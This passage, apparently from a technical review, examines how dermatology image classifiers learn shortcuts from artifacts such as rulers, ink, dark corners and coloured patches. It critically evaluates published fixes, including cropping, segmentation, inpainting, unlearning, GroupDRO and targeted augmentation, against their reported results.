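The planted links were also stronger than the natural one. Even the weakest, with frames on 10% of melanomas, had a correlation of 0.30 with the diagnosis, compared with 0.18 for natural rulers. Rane and colleagues would have matched the rulers by putting frames on only about 4% of melanomas. The weakest planted link lowered balanced accuracy by only 0.2 points when the frames disappeared, so the effect of natural rulers on the same measure could be too small to see. The networks trained with frames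 on 80% or 90% of melanomas show what a shortcut can do, but they are poor models of a classifier trained on the ordinary archive.

This objection does not apply to trap sets, because their artifacts are real, and an ordinary network still did badly on them. But the researchers had strengthened the links between artifacts and diagnosis there too, and when they reversed the link for rulers, they probably also reversed differences between clinics.

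Natural artifacts could also be easier to exploit in one respect. Rane and colleagues added their frames to randomly chosen melanoma images, so a frame indicated nothing about the picture except the diagnosis. A real ruler may come with a particular camera, clinic and kind of patient, all associated with the same diagnosis. The network would then have several cues to learn from, as it does with the coloured patches.

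A simple experiment could compare real rulers with the artificial frame directly. Researchers could cut rulers out of real pictures and paste them onto 10% of the melanomas for one network, then paste the frame onto 10% for another. If removing the frame reduced performance much more than removing the rulers, results from planted frames would overstate what networks learn from real rulers. The templates that Katsch and colleagues made from common artifacts would be a good starting point.

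## Cropping, segmentation and painting out artifacts

A person or a program can remove a misleading artifact, such as a ruler, by cropping the picture to the lesion, blacking out everything else, or painting skin over the artifact. Some researchers edit only the pictures given to an already trained classifier. The classifier then keeps any link it learned between artifacts and diagnoses, so it can still err when an edit misses an artifact.

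Other studies train a new network on edited pictures, but the editing can leave a new shortcut. Suppose 30% of melanoma pictures and 5% of nevus pictures contain a ruler, and a program paints over every one. Any trace the painting leaves is then six times as common in melanoma pictures, so it multiplies the odds of melanoma by six, just as the ruler did. The new network is sure to avoid this shortcut only if it can't detect the trace.

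### Cropping

Cropping gave the best results in the Heidelberg ink study, but that study had no cropped clean pictures for comparison. Maron, Hekler and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification*, tried cropping on PH2, where nearly every picture has dark corners. They had trained ResNet50 networks, a standard type of CNN, to tell melanomas from nevi, with five training runs on HAM10000 and five on the 2017 ISIC challenge set.

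On the original PH2 images, the HAM10000 networks detected 95.5% of the melanomas but recognised only 30.9% of the nevi as benign. The researchers then cropped each image by hand, just enough to remove the black corners. Specificity rose to 65.8%, while sensitivity fell only slightly, to 93.5%.

The same crop made the other networks worse. Sensitivity of the ISIC-trained networks fell from 82.0% to 67.5%, or about six more missed cancers among PH2's 40 melanomas, while specificity rose only from 85.4% to 89.4%. Maron and colleagues suspect that both groups of networks had linked black corners with melanoma, to different degrees. If so, removing the corners would lower every melanoma score, which helps a network that calls too many lesions malignant but harms one whose threshold suited images with corners. They also note that cropping changes the resolution and can cut off part of a lesion,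 so the corners may not explain everything. A clinic that starts cropping its images should recheck its threshold.

Hand cropping takes time, and automatic cropping needs a program that can find the lesion, which artifacts also make harder. Rehman, Ali and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning based skin lesion segmentation method*, report that programs for outlining lesions often mistake dark corners for the lesion. *CAMEO* has a similar problem with rulers, because it derives its lesion masks from a classifier's heat map, which responds strongly to the ruler's sharp edges. Without a correction, the ruler would end up in the mask and in every training picture made with it. The method therefore discards the outer margin of the picture and the zone where the ruler usually sits. This would miss a ruler in an unusual place and cut off the edge of a lesion that reached the margin.

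### Keeping only the lesion

Segmentation goes further than cropping because it removes the skin right up to the lesion's border. Maron and colleagues trained a U-Net, a network that labels each pixel as lesion or background, on ISIC pictures that already had outlines. They used it to remove the background from both the training and the test pictures, and compared the classifiers with ones that used whole pictures. The table gives balanced accuracy, averaged over the five runs.

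| Test pictures | HAM10000 networks, whole picture | HAM10000 networks, lesion only | ISIC 2017 networks, whole picture | ISIC 2017 networks, lesion only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held out from the same collection | 89.4% | 87.6% | 80.0% | 77.1% |
| The other public collection | 58.9% | 61.0% | 76.5% | 74.1% |
| PH2 | 63.2% | 84.4% | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Private pictures from Munich and Mannheim | 75.7% | 71.1% | 74.6% | 68.7% |
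| All test pictures | 66.7% | 75.6% | 78.3% | 77.4% |

Maron and colleagues conclude that segmentation removes artifacts beside the lesion without lowering overall performance. But the large gain for the HAM10000 networks comes almost entirely from PH2. Their AUC on PH2 rose only from 0.894 to 0.928, so most of the 21-point gain in balanced accuracy came from correcting scores that the dark corners had pushed up. The simple crop alone recovered 16 of those 21 points.

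The private pictures are the study's closest approximation to data from a new clinic, and segmentation lowered balanced accuracy on them by 4.6 and 5.9 points. Maron and colleagues suspect poor masks, but they had no hand-drawn outlines of those lesions to check the masks against. Poor masks can't fully explain the drop for the ISIC-trained networks, because segmentation raised their AUC on the private pictures from 0.814 to 0.880. Those networks ranked the lesions better but made more errors at the fixed threshold.

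PH2 made it easier to test whether the classifier depends on the masks themselves, because a dermatologist had outlined every lesion. Maron and colleagues replaced the U-Net's masks with the dermatologist's and had the networks classify the same lesions again. With these better outlines, the balanced accuracy of the ISIC-trained networks fell from 86.4% to 76.1%, and their specificity from 82.4% to 63.2%. The balanced accuracy of the HAM10000-trained networks fell by 2.4 points.

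The researchers think that the U-Net draws outlines in a recognisable style, perhaps with a certain smoothness or a certain width of skin around the lesion, and that the classifiers had come to depend on it. If so, segmentation replaced one irrelevant cue with another. *Refining skin lesions classification performance using geometric features of superpixels* states that its segmentation step avoids shortcut learning. The mask-swap result is a good reason to test that claim before relying on it, and the test needs only a second set of outlines.

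Segmentation also leaves in hair and rulers that cross the lesion, and it removes signs of risk in the surrounding skin, such as sun damage or extra blood vessels. The loss of those signs may be why networks given whole pictures did slightly better than networks given segmented ones on held-out pictures from their own collection, though traces of the clinic in the whole pictures could also explain it.

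### Hair

Hair removal is the oldest of these edits and still a routine step. Early programs smoothed the whole picture with a filter, which blurs the lesion as well as the hair. *Lesion Border Detection in Dermoscopy Images* (2010) also reports that one fast filtering scheme introduced false colours. Later programs first find the hair pixels, then estimate the skin or lesion behind them, as *Cascaded Hough Transform-Based Hair Mask Generation and Harmonic Inpainting* describes.

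DullRazor is the classic example. *Multi skin lesions classification using fine-tuning and data-augmentation applying NASNet* describes its procedure:

1. Find dark hairs with a morphological closing, an operation that erases dark structures narrower than a chosen size. Pixels that change a lot are probably hair.
2. Check that the candidate pixels have the shape of a hair.
3. Replace them with values interpolated from nearby pixels.
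4. Smooth the repair with a median filter, which gives each pixel the middle value of its neighbourhood.

The closing can also alter the lines of a pigment network, because they are thin and dark like hairs. *System for the Recognizing of Pigmented Skin Lesions* calls DullRazor's distortion of dark areas in lesions a significant drawback that can change diagnostic signs. Rehman and colleagues found that median filtering after hair removal often blurs the image.

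Newer methods use trained networks. *SegFormer Fine-Tuning with Dropout* (2025) outlines hairs with a transformer. *Advancing dermoscopy through a synthetic hair benchmark dataset* trains a network to remove hair using images with artificial hair added, so the skin underneath is known. Training penalised changes to hair-free pixels more heavily (weight 3.5) than errors where the hair had been (weight 2.5), which protects the lesion. Using an image similarity measure and visual inspection, the researchers found that the lesions kept their shape, colour and borders.

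Detecting hair accurately or outlining lesions better after removing it does not establish that a classifier does better on the cleaned pictures. In 2023, Bansal and Sundaramurthy criticized earlier work for measuring how accurately programs detected hair and ignoring the effect on diagnosis. Rehman and colleagues scored their own removal method on how well it helped a program outline lesions. *SkinNet-X*, published in 2026, still detects hair with morphological filters and paints it out before segmentation.

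Removing hair can do little to reduce shortcut learning on the ISIC images, because hair is only weakly linked to melanoma in them. Where hair hides part of a lesion, inpainting can't recover that part. It fills the gap with a guess based on neighbouring pixels, and a smooth guess can erase an irregularity that a dermatologist would want to see.

### Dark corners

Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues, in *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal*, measured how painting out dark corners affects diagnosis. They trained InceptionResNetV2, a large CNN, on 5,512 pictures without dark corners, then tested it on 4,124 pictures with dark corners, before and after filling the corners in to look like skin. Half the pictures in each set were melanomas.

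They compared two classical inpainting algorithms, neither of which is trained on other images. The Navier-Stokes method uses equations from fluid flow to continue lines of equal brightness from the visible skin into the gap. Telea's method works inward from the edge of the gap, giving each missing pixel a weighted average of the known pixels near it. Both produce smooth skin without real texture.

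| Size of dark corners | Accuracy: unedited | Accuracy: Navier-Stokes | Accuracy: Telea | AUC: unedited | AUC: Navier-Stokes | AUC: Telea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 51% | 62% | 61% | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 57% | 58% | 59% | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Small | 59% | 58% | 58% | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Under 1% of the picture | 58% | 57% | 57% | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| All | 57% | 59% | 59% | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

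Only large corners caused many errors for the algorithms to fix. With large corners in the image, the network called 99% of the benign lesions malignant. Telea's method raised specificity from 1% to 50%, or about 207 fewer false alarms among 423 benign lesions. It also lowered sensitivity from 99% to 72%, so the network missed about 114 more of the 423 melanomas. The higher AUC means that this trade was better than changing the threshold would have given, but the additional missed melanomas could still harm patients.

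This network had never seen a dark corner in training, so its false alarms can't come from a learned shortcut. The corners may have caused them by being unfamiliar or by resembling dark pigment, since the researchers point out that some melanomas are dark brown or black. The experiment therefore shows that painting out an unfamiliar artifact can undo some of the harm it causes, but it doesn't test a network that has learned to rely on corners.

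The bottom rows of the table suggest a bigger problem than the corners. The network reached an AUC of 0.88 on its validation pictures, which had no corners, but only 0.65 on test pictures where corners took up less than 1% of the area. Corners that small can hardly explain so large a drop, so most of it must have another cause, such as different clinics in the two sets, or pictures of the same lesion in both the training and the validation data. Pewton and colleagues also had to add 1,493 hand-picked benign pictures to the test set, because they found corners much more often on melanomas in the ISIC Balanced set they started from. Cassidy and colleagues' artifact labels for that set show the opposite.

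Painting out small dark corners appeared to make the network rely more on the visible part of the image, but it did not improve diagnosis. Pewton and colleagues compared the brightness of heat maps inside and outside the area that the corners left visible. The two were about equal before painting. Afterwards, the visible area was brighter by about 19 points on a scale of 255, while the AUC fell from 0.63 to 0.62. The researchers prefer adding synthetic corners to the training images, partly because painting is slow and it is unclear what new features it introduces.

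### Coloured patches

The coloured patches in the ISIC archive allow a much sharper test because they appear in only one class. For *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) downloaded 2,506 malignant and 19,298 benign pictures. Patches appeared in 8,973 of the benign pictures (46%) and in none of the malignant ones. The team trained a VGG16 on 80% of the pictures and classified a lesion as malignant if the model's score was at least 0.4.

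They then edited the test pictures in two ways. They cut patches out of benign pictures and pasted them beside cancers, then dropped the pictures in which a patch covered part of the lesion, which left 361 of 492. They also painted the patches out of benign pictures with a neural network, which they had adapted to skin by training it to fill random ovals in patch-free pictures. Existing masks did not always cover a whole patch, so they widened the masks to keep the network from extending the leftover rim of colour and rebuilding the patch.

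Finally, they painted the patches out of the training pictures, trained a second VGG16 on the result, and repeated the tests.

| | Trained on original pictures | Trained on painted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, cancers as photographed | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Sensitivity, same cancers with a patch inserted | 19.1% | 51.2% |
| Calls that changed when a patch was inserted | 69.5% | 33.5% |
| Specificity, benign lesions with a patch | 99.9% | 99.9% |
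| Specificity, same lesions with the patch painted out | 78.8% | 99.3% |
| Specificity, benign lesions that never had a patch | 53.7% | 58.6% |

Inserting a patch changed the first network's classification of 69.5% of the 361 cancers, or about 251. Nauta and colleagues describe this figure as a share of the cancers that the network had first classified correctly, but the sensitivities show that it is a share of all 361. Inserting a patch made the network miss about 78% of the cancers that it had first classified correctly.

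Training on images with the patches painted out roughly halved the harm from inserted patches. Inserting a patch still changed the new network's prediction for 33.5% of the cancers, and the network missed nearly half of all cancers that had a patch beside them. Painting skin over the same area instead caused no comparable drop in the scores, so the patch's covering of skin doesn't explain these errors.

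Nauta and colleagues suggest that the patch was unfamiliar to the network. That is plausible, but an unfamiliar object should raise some scores and lower others, and the score fell for 93.4% of the cancers. Scraps of patch left after the painting could have preserved a weaker link between patches and benign lesions, or the patch's bright, even colour may resemble something the network learned from benign lesions. Training a network on the archive without the pictures that had patches, then inserting patches into the test images, would show how much of the drop comes from unfamiliarity.

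The last two rows of the table suggest that images with painted-out patches still differed in some other way from images that never had a patch. The second network recognised 99.3% of the benign lesions whose patches the team had painted out, but only 58.6% of the benign lesions that never had one. Nauta and colleagues think that patches may occur on easier lesions. The network could also be recognising other traces of the study of children's moles. The first network's overall specificity of 75% was an average of near-perfect and near-random performance, which the single figure does not show.

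### The trace that painting leaves

The classifier could have learned to associate painted skin with benign lesions, because every painted training picture was benign. Nauta and colleagues tested for this by painting random ovals into test pictures that had no patches. They concluded there was little evidence of it, although their figures are less reassuring than that conclusion.

| Test pictures without patches | Trained on original pictures | Trained on painted pictures |
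|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, unedited | 90.2% | 86.8% |
| Sensitivity, random oval painted | 87.0% | 79.3% |
| Specificity, unedited | 53.7% | 58.6% |
| Specificity, random oval painted | 55.9% | 63.2% |

Random painting made both networks more likely to predict "benign". It lowered sensitivity by 3.2 points in the first network and by 7.5 points in the second, which had been trained on painted pictures. Some ovals covered part of a lesion, but both networks were tested on the same ovals, so the larger drop needs another explanation. The second network may have learned to link painted skin with benign lesions, which would produce this pattern. The effect is small compared with that of the original patches, and each network was trained only once, so chance could account for some of it.

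The set-up also gave the network little opportunity to learn the trace left by painting. Nauta and colleagues adjusted only the final layers and kept the layers that extract features as they were after training on everyday photographs. A network that could adjust all its layers might detect painted skin far more easily, and the team warns that a more sophisticated classifier could do so. They suggest painting random areas in training pictures of both diagnoses, which would make the trace equally common on cancers and moles. This precaution takes little effort and works for any artifact and any painting method.

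### Diffusion models

Diffusion models can paint skin with realistic texture, which should leave a fainter trace than smooth filling, but they also make mistakes. *Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification* (2026) uses one to paint over lesions and produce pictures of healthy skin. Reviewers discarded 25 of the 334 results for visible faults, and masks drawn by a program led to more discards than masks drawn by hand. Rulers and ink marks are usually easier to cover than a whole lesion. But if the same share failed, painting out the 3,445 rulers that Wegley and colleagues counted in ISIC 2019 would produce about 250 faulty pictures that someone would have to find.

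Wegley and colleagues published their masks so that others could remove artifacts in this way, but they ran no removal experiment. Painting out rulers alone would first require separating them from hair, because both are in the same mask file.

Jin, Gerych and Ghassemi (2024), in *MaskMedPaint*, use a diffusion model differently. They keep the lesion and repaint everything around it in the style of the hospital where the classifier will work. The procedure has three steps:

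1. Adapt Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, to labelled pictures from the first hospital.
2. Collect unlabelled pictures from the second hospital, paint out their lesions, and teach the model what the remaining backgrounds look like.
3. Protect the lesion in each training picture with a mask, let the model repaint the rest, and train the classifier on the original and repainted pictures together.

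For skin lesions, both "hospitals" were subsets of the 2018 ISIC challenge set. Rulers were associated with melanoma in the first subset, and an ordinary network did so badly on the second that the association there must have been reversed.

| Classifier | Accuracy, first subset | Accuracy, second subset |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.0% | 14.6% |
| Lesion only, background masked out | 67.1% | 38.5% |
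| Repainted backgrounds added | 74.6% | 34.4% |
| Best case, trained on a larger set with artifact labels | 62.8% | 74.2% |

Repainting more than doubled accuracy on the second subset, but accuracy remained below chance. Masking out the background did slightly better, though the confidence intervals overlap. Jin and colleagues ran a ruler detector on the repainted images and found that the repainting model had added rulers to 39.3% of the benign images and removed them from 46.9% of the malignant ones.

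That leaves much of the link between rulers and malignancy in place. If every malignant picture started with a ruler, no benign picture did, and each original had one repainted copy in the training set, rulers would appear on about 77% of the malignant pictures and 20% of the benign ones. Seeing a ruler would still multiply the odds of malignancy by almost 4. Because the originals stay in the training set, the repainted copies could cancel the link only if rulers were more common on the benign copies than on the malignant ones.

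The lesion-only network also scored below 50%, even though its input contained no background. Some rulers may have crossed the lesions, or the lesions photographed with rulers may have differed in size or in the clinic they came from, and painting out the background would not fix either problem.

### When the ruler is useful

Painting out a ruler also removes the scale that shows a lesion's size, which matters because dermatologists are more suspicious of lesions over 6 mm across. *GraphDerm* (Yousefzadeh, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the ruler to recover lesion size.

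They screened the 25,331 ISIC 2019 pictures and set aside the 5,704 (22.5%) with visible rulers, close to the share reported by Gómez-Martínez and colleagues. They drew artificial rulers onto the remaining pictures to make 39,254 training examples with known ruler positions and scales, and trained a U-Net to outline the rulers. A program then counts how many pairs of ruler pixels lie at each distance from one another. Because tick marks are evenly spaced, the count peaks at the spacing between ticks, and a small network converts the pattern into pixels per millimetre. Combined with the lesion's outline, this scale gives the lesion's area and perimeter in physical units.

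The average error was 1.5 pixels per millimetre. If a picture 512 pixels wide shows 20 mm of skin, one millimetre covers about 26 pixels. The error would then be about 6%, or roughly a third of a millimetre on a 6 mm mole. But the root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes more weight, was 6.6, so the method must have been badly wrong on a few pictures. The researchers had no pictures of real rulers with expert-checked scales to test it on.

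Yousefzadeh and colleagues' classifier treats each picture as a node in a network and connects pictures that are alike in lesion size, age, sex and body site. Its AUC averaged 0.981 over eight diagnoses, compared with 0.944 for a classifier that used the image alone. The researchers did not report what size adds without the other information, so it is unclear how much the ruler contributed. They also connected pictures by the name of the source collection, which gives the classifier information that other researchers try to hide from it. They tested it only on ISIC 2019, so the gain may not carry over to a new clinic.

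A ruler in a picture indicates both the lesion's size and that someone chose to measure it, but only the size is a sign of disease. A dermoscope with fixed magnification could supply the size for every picture without a ruler in view. Rulers give sizes only for the lesions that someone measured. If a classifier receives those sizes and blanks for the other lesions, it can use the blanks to identify the pictures that had no ruler, even after every ruler has been painted out.

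## Training methods meant to stop a model using artifacts

Painting out a ruler can leave a trace, and a network trained on the edited images can learn to use that trace instead. Other methods leave the ruler in the image and change the training so that using the ruler does little to improve the network's training performance. Nearly all of these methods require knowing which training images contain the artifact, so they act directly only on artifacts that someone has labelled.

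### Unlearning

A CNN classifier has a feature extractor, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called features, and a small final part, the head, which turns the features into a malignancy score. Unlearning adds a second head that uses the same features to predict whether the picture contains an artifact such as a ruler. If that head succeeds, the features carry information about the ruler, and training is meant to remove that information.

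Bissoto and colleagues used a version called Learning Not to Learn:

1. Train the extractor and the diagnosis head in the ordinary way for 100 epochs, or passes through the training pictures.
2. Add the artifact head and train it to detect the artifact from the features.
3. Reverse the sign of the correction that the artifact head sends back to the extractor, and multiply it by 0.3. The head gets better at finding the ruler while the extractor gets worse at supplying evidence of it.
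4. Train all the parts together for another 100 epochs.

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei give the objective, which in simplified notation is:

total = L_diagnosis + λ × E[log Q(b | features)] − μ × L_artifact

L_diagnosis and L_artifact are the errors of the two heads, and Q(b | features) is the probability that the artifact head gives to the answer b, such as "ruler" or "no ruler". λ and μ set the weight of each term. The extractor and the diagnosis head minimise the total, which pushes the artifact head's error up. The artifact head maximises the total, mainly by reducing its own error. The middle term is lowest when the artifact head is undecided. This term matters because if the head were always wrong, reversing its answers would still reveal whether a ruler is present.

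Another version, Turning a Blind Eye, trains the extractor to push the artifact head towards giving every answer equal probability. It first trains the artifact head alone, then trains the extractor to minimise L_diagnosis + α × L_conf, where the confusion loss L_conf is −Σ (1/n) log p over the head's n possible answers. With two answers, the confusion loss is 1.20 when the head gives a ruler 90% probability and 0.69, the lowest possible value, when it gives each answer 50%. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei also tested a hybrid that adds the reversed correction to the confusion loss.

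### Seven artifacts at once

Bissoto and colleagues added seven artifact heads to a network, one for each artifact they had labelled by hand. They trained on trap sets, where the link between artifact and diagnosis reverses at test time, and also tested on the Atlas, which has both dermoscopic pictures and ordinary close-up photographs. For comparison, they trained networks on pictures that all had the same averaged background. The table gives AUCs averaged over five splits.

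| Training | Network | Trap set | Atlas, dermoscopic | Atlas, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Inception-v4 | 0.526 | 0.785 | 0.634 |
| Identical backgrounds | Inception-v4 | 0.558 | 0.724 | not tested |
| Ordinary | ResNet-18 | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
| Identical backgrounds | ResNet-18 | 0.624 | 0.705 | not tested |
| Unlearning | ResNet-18 | 0.514 | 0.760 | 0.682 |
| Unlearning | ResNet-152 | 0.545 | 0.784 | 0.701 |

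Neither unlearning network did much better than chance on the trap set. Bissoto and colleagues considered the method state of the art, but concluded that it was not ready for skin lesions and had improved results only on the Atlas photographs.

That last gain, from 0.634 to 0.701, is uncertain because the researchers did not train an ordinary ResNet-152, so it compares two different networks. With ResNet-18, which allows a direct comparison, unlearning raised the AUC by 0.067 on the trap set, 0.038 on the dermoscopic Atlas pictures and only 0.024 on the photographs, about the size of the variation between splits. On the trap set, this moved the network from slightly worse than chance at ranking lesions to close to chance.

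Three changes to the method brought no improvement:

- They moved to the 25,331 images of ISIC 2019, using networks to infer the artifact labels and lesion outlines.
- They attached the artifact heads deeper in ResNet-152, after the second or the third of its four main blocks, so that unlearning could reach more complex features.
- They made the artifact heads deeper, hoping that better detectors would send the extractor more useful corrections.

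Bissoto and colleagues' explanation was that the artifacts and the diagnosis were entangled in the features. This is almost unavoidable in the trap set, where the released files show rulers in 81% of the melanoma pictures and 31% of the benign pictures used for training. Even if a network ignored rulers and recognised every melanoma from the lesion alone, a ruler head could guess "ruler" for every melanoma and "no ruler" for everything else, and be right about 81% of the melanomas and 69% of the benign lesions. The reversed correction would then penalise the extractor for recognising melanoma. The stronger the link between ruler and diagnosis, the more information about the disease the network has to discard to remove information about the ruler.

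The objective above trains the ruler head on melanomas and benign lesions together. Training it separately on each group would avoid most of this conflict, because the diagnosis doesn't help predict which images within a group contain a ruler.

According to Bissoto and colleagues, editing backgrounds also failed because hair, bubbles and even rulers often lie over the lesion, where a new background can't remove them. They thought researchers would have to separate artifacts from diagnosis inside the model's features.

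### One artifact at a time

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei objected that the 2020 experiment never tested the seven heads separately, so one harmful head or a bad interaction between heads could have worsened the whole network's performance. They also objected to applying one technique to every artifact. They tried three kinds of unlearning on each of the two artifacts that had harmed the Heidelberg product's performance, ink and scale bars.

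For ink, they used the skewed ISIC training set described earlier, in which every inked lesion was malignant. They built a ruler training set the same way, with 18 copies of each malignant image that had a ruler. The Heidelberg scale bar images were not available, so they drew rulers onto the clean images from the ink study. Each AUC is the average of six training runs.

| Training | Ink network, clean pictures | Ink network, inked pictures | Ruler network, clean pictures | Ruler network, pictures with rulers |
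|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.990 | 0.902 | 0.999 | 0.831 |
| Learning Not to Learn | 0.991 | 0.957 | 0.997 | 0.874 |
| Turning a Blind Eye | 0.998 | 0.917 | 0.992 | 0.938 |
| Hybrid | 0.998 | 0.949 | 0.999 | 0.958 |

Unlearning helped in every case, but the method that worked best for ink worked least well for rulers. On pictures with rulers, the hybrid reduced the number of melanoma-nevus pairs ranked in the wrong order from about 416 to 103, out of 2,461. The same network misordered only about 2 pairs on clean pictures, so rulers still made its rankings worse.

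These results come from favourable conditions. Each training set had one exaggerated link between an artifact and the diagnosis, and the artifact head was trained on hand-checked or hand-entered labels for that same artifact. The researchers also reported only AUCs, which don't measure how many false alarms remain at a fixed threshold.

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei then returned to the unskewed ISIC data and tried to train networks not to rely on which camera took a picture. They used image size as a proxy for the camera, after the ISIC organisers told them that size was linked to the pictures' source. Eight sizes covered 98% of the training set. They compared each method with ordinary training, using five network designs and five test sets, one of them from the ISIC archive.

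Turning a Blind Eye gave a higher AUC than ordinary training in 18 of the 25 comparisons, the hybrid in 16, and Learning Not to Learn in only 10. The result depended heavily on the network. Turning a Blind Eye improved EfficientNet-B3 on all five test sets and made ResNet-101 worse on all five. Its gains were mostly on ordinary photographs, and on the dermoscopic Atlas pictures it helped only two of the five networks. Two of the paper's tables also appear to report the same set-up with AUCs that differ by up to 0.028, so small differences in AUC mean little.

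They also applied ruler unlearning to a ResNeXt-101 network, using the unskewed data. The results table lists the same baseline figures as for a different network, EfficientNet-B3, which makes the gains look too large. Compared with the ordinary ResNeXt-101 in their other table, the AUC barely changed on the two Atlas sets (from 0.819 to 0.818 and from 0.616 to 0.610) and on photographs from the Asan collection (from 0.768 to 0.760). It rose from 0.853 to 0.886 and from 0.744 to 0.882 on two benchmark sets of 100 images each. With 20 malignant and 80 benign images, the standard error of an AUC near 0.8 is about 0.06, so the smaller rise could easily be chance.

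### Training for the worst group

*Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* doesn't try to erase the artifact from the features. It divides the training pictures into groups by artifact and diagnosis, and trains the network to do well in all of them. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the pictures. GroupDRO, the method used here, minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

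ordinary training: minimise (1/n) × Σ loss(picture)

GroupDRO: minimise max over groups e of (average loss in group e)

In the invented trap set from earlier, the training pictures show 40 melanomas with rulers, 10 melanomas without, 10 nevi with rulers and 40 nevi without. A network that uses only the ruler gets 80% of them right but misclassifies all 10 melanomas without rulers and all 10 nevi with them. A network that uses only the lesion and gets 75% right in every group has a lower average, so ordinary training would favour the ruler. GroupDRO would favour the lesion, because the lesion network gets 75% right in its worst group and the ruler network gets 0%.

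Seven artifacts, each present or absent, and two diagnoses give 2⁷ × 2 = 256 possible groups. More than 90 of these occurred in the training data, some with few pictures. A network can classify the pictures in a small group correctly by memorising them, so the method uses stronger regularisation to discourage memorising and a setting that puts more emphasis on small groups.

The last step, NoiseCrop, is the test-time edit mentioned earlier. It enlarges the lesion and replaces the skin around it with noise. The table shows AUCs on the trap set at full strength.

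| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.58 |
| Representation Self-Challenging | 0.59 |
| GroupDRO | 0.68 |
| Ordinary training, NoiseCrop test pictures | above 0.72 |
| GroupDRO, NoiseCrop test pictures | 0.74 |

The gain of 0.16 from the first row to the last was the first success the researchers knew of in debiasing skin lesion models, but most of it came from editing the test images. Once NoiseCrop had removed the background, GroupDRO added at most 0.02.

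The paper lists the 2020 unlearning result beside these figures as 0.54, but that network was a ResNet-152 trained on the smaller 2018 collection, while these were ResNet-50s trained on ISIC 2019. More data probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Bissoto and colleagues had already tried unlearning on ISIC 2019 without success. The change of objective is a more likely explanation, since GroupDRO doesn't penalise a network for recognising melanoma and uses the few training pictures in which the artifact points to the wrong diagnosis.

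Worst-group training can't correct a shortcut without images that contradict it. The archive has almost no melanomas beside coloured patches, so a network that classifies every lesion beside a patch as benign makes no errors in the groups that exist, and the worst-group objective does not penalize the shortcut.

On trap sets with little bias, GroupDRO scored below ordinary training. The researchers attribute this to the model losing shortcuts that help when artifacts are linked to diagnoses in the same way in the training and test pictures. They chose GroupDRO's settings using validation pictures taken from the biased training data, as a clinic would have to. Using the test data to choose them raised the best result to 0.77.

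### From trap sets to other hospitals

Performance on the trap set poorly predicted performance on outside collections. *Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* tested the same networks on PH2, on the dermoscopic images and photographs of Derm7pt, and on PAD-UFES-20, a set of smartphone photographs. GroupDRO alone helped on PH2 however biased the training set was. It helped on the Derm7pt photographs only when the training set was strongly biased, and it did not help on the Derm7pt dermoscopic images.

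The full method, with NoiseCrop, did best on the trap set but consistently beat ordinary training only on PAD-UFES-20. The paper reports improvements on three of the four collections, but that count combines results from versions with and without NoiseCrop, whereas a clinic would have to choose one version in advance.

The researchers' explanation is that the networks learned to avoid particular artifacts without relying more on signs of disease. PH2 has dark corners and PAD-UFES-20 has ink, both of which appear in the ISIC training set. Derm7pt has few dark corners and a different style of ruler.

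They considered two explanations for NoiseCrop's poor results on images from outside ISIC. The random background might have confused the networks, but it had caused no such trouble on ISIC images. They thought it more plausible that the networks had been using other, unlabelled background cues, which NoiseCrop removed. If so, the scores without NoiseCrop overstate how well the networks recognise disease, though some of the lost cues could be legitimate.

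### Planting artifacts on every diagnosis

*Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* adds artifacts to training pictures at random, regardless of diagnosis, so that they no longer help predict it. The researchers labelled artifacts by hand and combined these labels with earlier ones, covering about 4,000 ISIC pictures in total. Frames appeared on 26% of the malignant pictures and 5% of the benign ones. They then trained networks while inserting a frame or a ruler into each picture with a fixed probability p.

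Before any insertion, a frame is 5 times as common on malignant pictures as on benign ones, so by the odds rule it multiplies the odds of malignancy by 5. With p = 0.5, half of the unframed pictures gain a frame. Frames are then expected on about 63% of malignant and 53% of benign pictures, which lowers the factor to 1.2.

Inserting frames does not change the evidence from a missing frame, because it removes the same share of frameless pictures from each diagnosis. A missing frame therefore multiplies the odds of melanoma by about 0.78 both before and after insertion. The total change in odds from adding a frame falls from a factor of about 6.4 to about 1.5. Only inserting a frame into every picture (p = 1) would remove this effect completely, but then the network would never see a picture without a frame in training.

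The researchers tested three networks on frames and, separately, on rulers. They inserted each artifact into every test picture and counted how many predictions switched. They used different frames for training and testing, so the networks could not memorise the test frames. The table shows, for each network, the value of p with the fewest switched predictions.

| Network and artifact | p | Switched, ordinary training | Switched, targeted training | F1 on clean pictures, ordinary | F1 on clean pictures, targeted |
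|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, frames | 0.5 | 25.6% | 0.7% | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| EfficientNet, frames | 0.25 | 6.7% | 2.5% | 86.6 | 83.2 |
| ViT, frames | 1 | 66.6% | 1.2% | 88.9 | 90.3 |
| DenseNet, rulers | 0.25 | 1.9% | 1.0% | 89.6 | 89.8 |
| EfficientNet, rulers | 1 | 2.3% | 1.2% | 87.9 | 88.6 |
| ViT, rulers | 1 | 2.5% | 0.4% | 88.9 | 78.8 |

The DenseNet result for frames is the best evidence for the method, because the frames lost nearly all of their effect and the score on clean pictures did not change. The ViT result for rulers is much less encouraging, because its F1 on clean pictures fell by 10 points, which conflicts with the paper's description of the added error as negligible. Only 0.4% of the ViT's predictions switched, but a low switching rate alone proves little, because a network that gave every picture the same answer would never switch.

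The hand labels are also relevant to the disagreement over rulers. In the hand-labelled pictures, rulers appeared in 29% of the malignant ones and 21% of the benign ones, a ratio of 1.4. This is close to the weak link with melanoma that the broad ruler counts suggested.

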